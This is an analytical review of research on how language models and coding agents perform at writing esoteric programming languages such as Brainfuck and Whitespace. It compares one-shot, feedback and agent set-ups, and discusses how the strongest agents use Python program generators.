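GPT-5.4's single answers failed in two main ways. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% of its attempts broke the language's rules, while 35% to 60% ran to the end but printed the wrong output. It often had the right algorithm but moved one cell too far or sent the program in the wrong direction. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of attempts were invalid and never ran. In Shakespeare, for example, it let characters speak before introducing them.

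Sharma and Chopra think rarity explains the difference, with models failing at syntax in the rarest languages and at logic in the less rare ones. Their counts don't quite fit this, since Whitespace has more tagged projects (125) than Befunge-98 (86).

In Whitespace, models typically added visible text, such as an English introduction. The language normally ignores visible characters, as the paper says, but the benchmark's interpreter rejected them. Ignoring them might not have made many more programs work, because the spaces and line breaks in an English sentence would still count as commands.

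The breakdown of errors also differs between versions of the study. The project page for the first version, *EsoLang-Bench*, lists crashes as 93% of errors in Befunge-98 and 59% in Shakespeare. The split between syntax and logic errors may therefore depend on which models and methods the researchers counted.

### Whether the languages are simply harder

Esoteric programming languages are hard for people too. Singer and Draper (2025), in *Let's Take Esoteric Programming Languages Seriously*, call them challenging to learn, and some have deliberately obscure designs. Even someone who knew Brainfuck perfectly would need far longer to add two numbers in it than in Python.

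Sharma and Chopra reply to this objection in an appendix. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' single-digit scores, because AI systems have performed at medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and made new mathematical discoveries. They add that models do well in less common practical languages such as Rust.

I don't think this answers the objection.

 

The perfect scores in Python had already shown that the algorithms were not the obstacle. The important difference between languages is whether they turn an easy algorithm into a long and fragile program. Rust doesn't, because it has variables, functions and ordinary numbers. A better test would use an invented language and vary how much of it a model saw in training. Sharma and Chopra accept that they would need such an experiment to show that rarity is the cause.

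The paper also reports no results for human programmers. One author wrote solutions to most of the problems using the same documentation, so those problems are solvable. But that author could run each program as often as necessary, while the models had one attempt or a few rounds of feedback. Each answer was also limited to 32,000 tokens, so a long program might not have fitted if the model's reasoning counted towards that limit.

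These limits can't explain all the failures. Giving GPT-5.4 eight independent attempts at each problem raised its Befunge-98 score only from 5.0% to 8.8%. One of the unsolved problems requires only replacing spaces with underscores, which takes a line or two of Brainfuck.

### The same model as a coding agent

The project page for the first version presented the strong conclusion that code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". The best coding agent at that point had solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems.

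Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported very different results. It tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents worked through the 80 problems in order and could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and reuse their earlier code. They had three submissions per problem and were told only how many of the six hidden tests had passed, whereas the earlier feedback had included the inputs and correct outputs.

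The table shows how many of the 80 problems GPT-5.4 solved, at its highest reasoning setting in every case:

| Set-up | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Up to five rounds of feedback | 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Full coding agent | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The model's training was the same in every row, so a lack of training data can't by itself explain the low scores in the first two rows. GPT-5.4 could solve nearly all the problems once it had tools and time.

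Other agents varied enormously:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average in the four rare languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 75.1% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 59.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 41.8% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 50.8% | 11.3% |

(The Kimi result is doubtful, because the paper's list of settings gives the model's identifier as `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of an earlier model.)

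Sharma and colleagues argue that rare languages reveal differences between agents that familiar benchmarks hide. SWE-bench Verified fits this claim, since all six agents score within 7 points of one another. But on Terminal-Bench, which uses ordinary command-line tools, the agents rank in almost the same order as in Brainfuck, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. Much of the difference between them in Brainfuck therefore seems to appear in familiar work too.

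### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a technique known as metaprogramming. When Opus 4.6 was asked to add two integers in Brainfuck, it first wrote 1,884 characters directly and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-character output passed. In Python it could name each memory cell and reuse the same code for every carry, and the generator kept track of the positions.

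Sharma and colleagues banned generators to see how much they mattered. GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. These drops probably exaggerate the effect a little, because the ban also took away the agents' command line, which they could have used for other things, such as test scripts. The generators didn't have to be written in Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript generators and 79 with Rust ones, and Opus 4.6 solved 63 and 55.

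Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems, compared with 5 in the earlier test, which allowed a few rounds of feedback. That test evidently underestimated how well the model could write Brainfuck directly, but the model still did far worse than in Python, where it had a perfect score.

Weaker agents gained little from being told about the technique, but some gained a great deal from working code. The researchers gave them either written advice or a small library of Python helper functions, based mainly on what Opus 4.6 had built. Neither contained solutions to the problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved:

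| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use a generator but had not managed to build a good one. This also helps explain why the agents' scores are so far apart. An agent that builds good helper functions early can reuse them for dozens of problems, while one that doesn't will fail most of them. The 80 results in a language are therefore far from independent, and a 50-point gap may be due to one piece of engineering.

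Models stronger than GPT-5.4 have come out since, so these 80 problems are probably too easy to separate the leading agents now. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems every six months, starting in November 2026.

### Languages closer to Python

Worked examples can help much more than they did in EsoLang-Bench. Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, had models write solutions, checked them by hand and used the correct ones as examples in later prompts. Accuracy in Pyth, a very terse language derived from Python, rose from 16.7% to 30.8%. In Minipy, another language, the HumanEval score rose from 51% to 65%.

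Sharma and Chopra's explanation is that a model can use its knowledge of Python in these languages but not in Brainfuck or Unlambda. That is plausible, but the examples also differed. Wang and colleagues found that a few examples similar to the problem could help a lot, whereas EsoLang-Bench used the same three easy examples for every problem in a language. Any benefit from examples is also hard to see when a model can barely write a valid program.

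The number of examples may also matter. In one of the non-coding tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 9, where 8 + 1 is written as 10. It got 39% right with no examples and 88% with sixteen.

### How much of this ordinary programming needs

Writing Brainfuck in one attempt mainly tests whether a model can track many small details in an awkward notation without checking its work. Programmers rarely have to do that, because they can run their code, and most languages have named variables and functions so that nobody needs to remember which cell holds which number.

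The agent version is closer to real work. Sharma and colleagues compare it to working with a company's private configuration format or in-house language, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. The agent has to read the documentation, experiment and perhaps build a tool, as the best agents did in this test. In-house languages are usually much easier to write in than Brainfuck, so an agent that fails in Brainfuck might still cope with them.

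GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its coding skill is mostly memorised Python. The weaker agents' results show that a good score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't guarantee the same flexibility. Haiku 4.5 was only 5 points behind GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified but 75 points behind in the rare languages. That difference may matter little to someone who works entirely in Python.

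The algorithms were all familiar. Sorting a list, finding a greatest common divisor and computing Fibonacci numbers are textbook exercises that the models could already solve in Python. Success in an unfamiliar language shows that an agent can express a known method under new rules, but not that it could devise one it had never seen.
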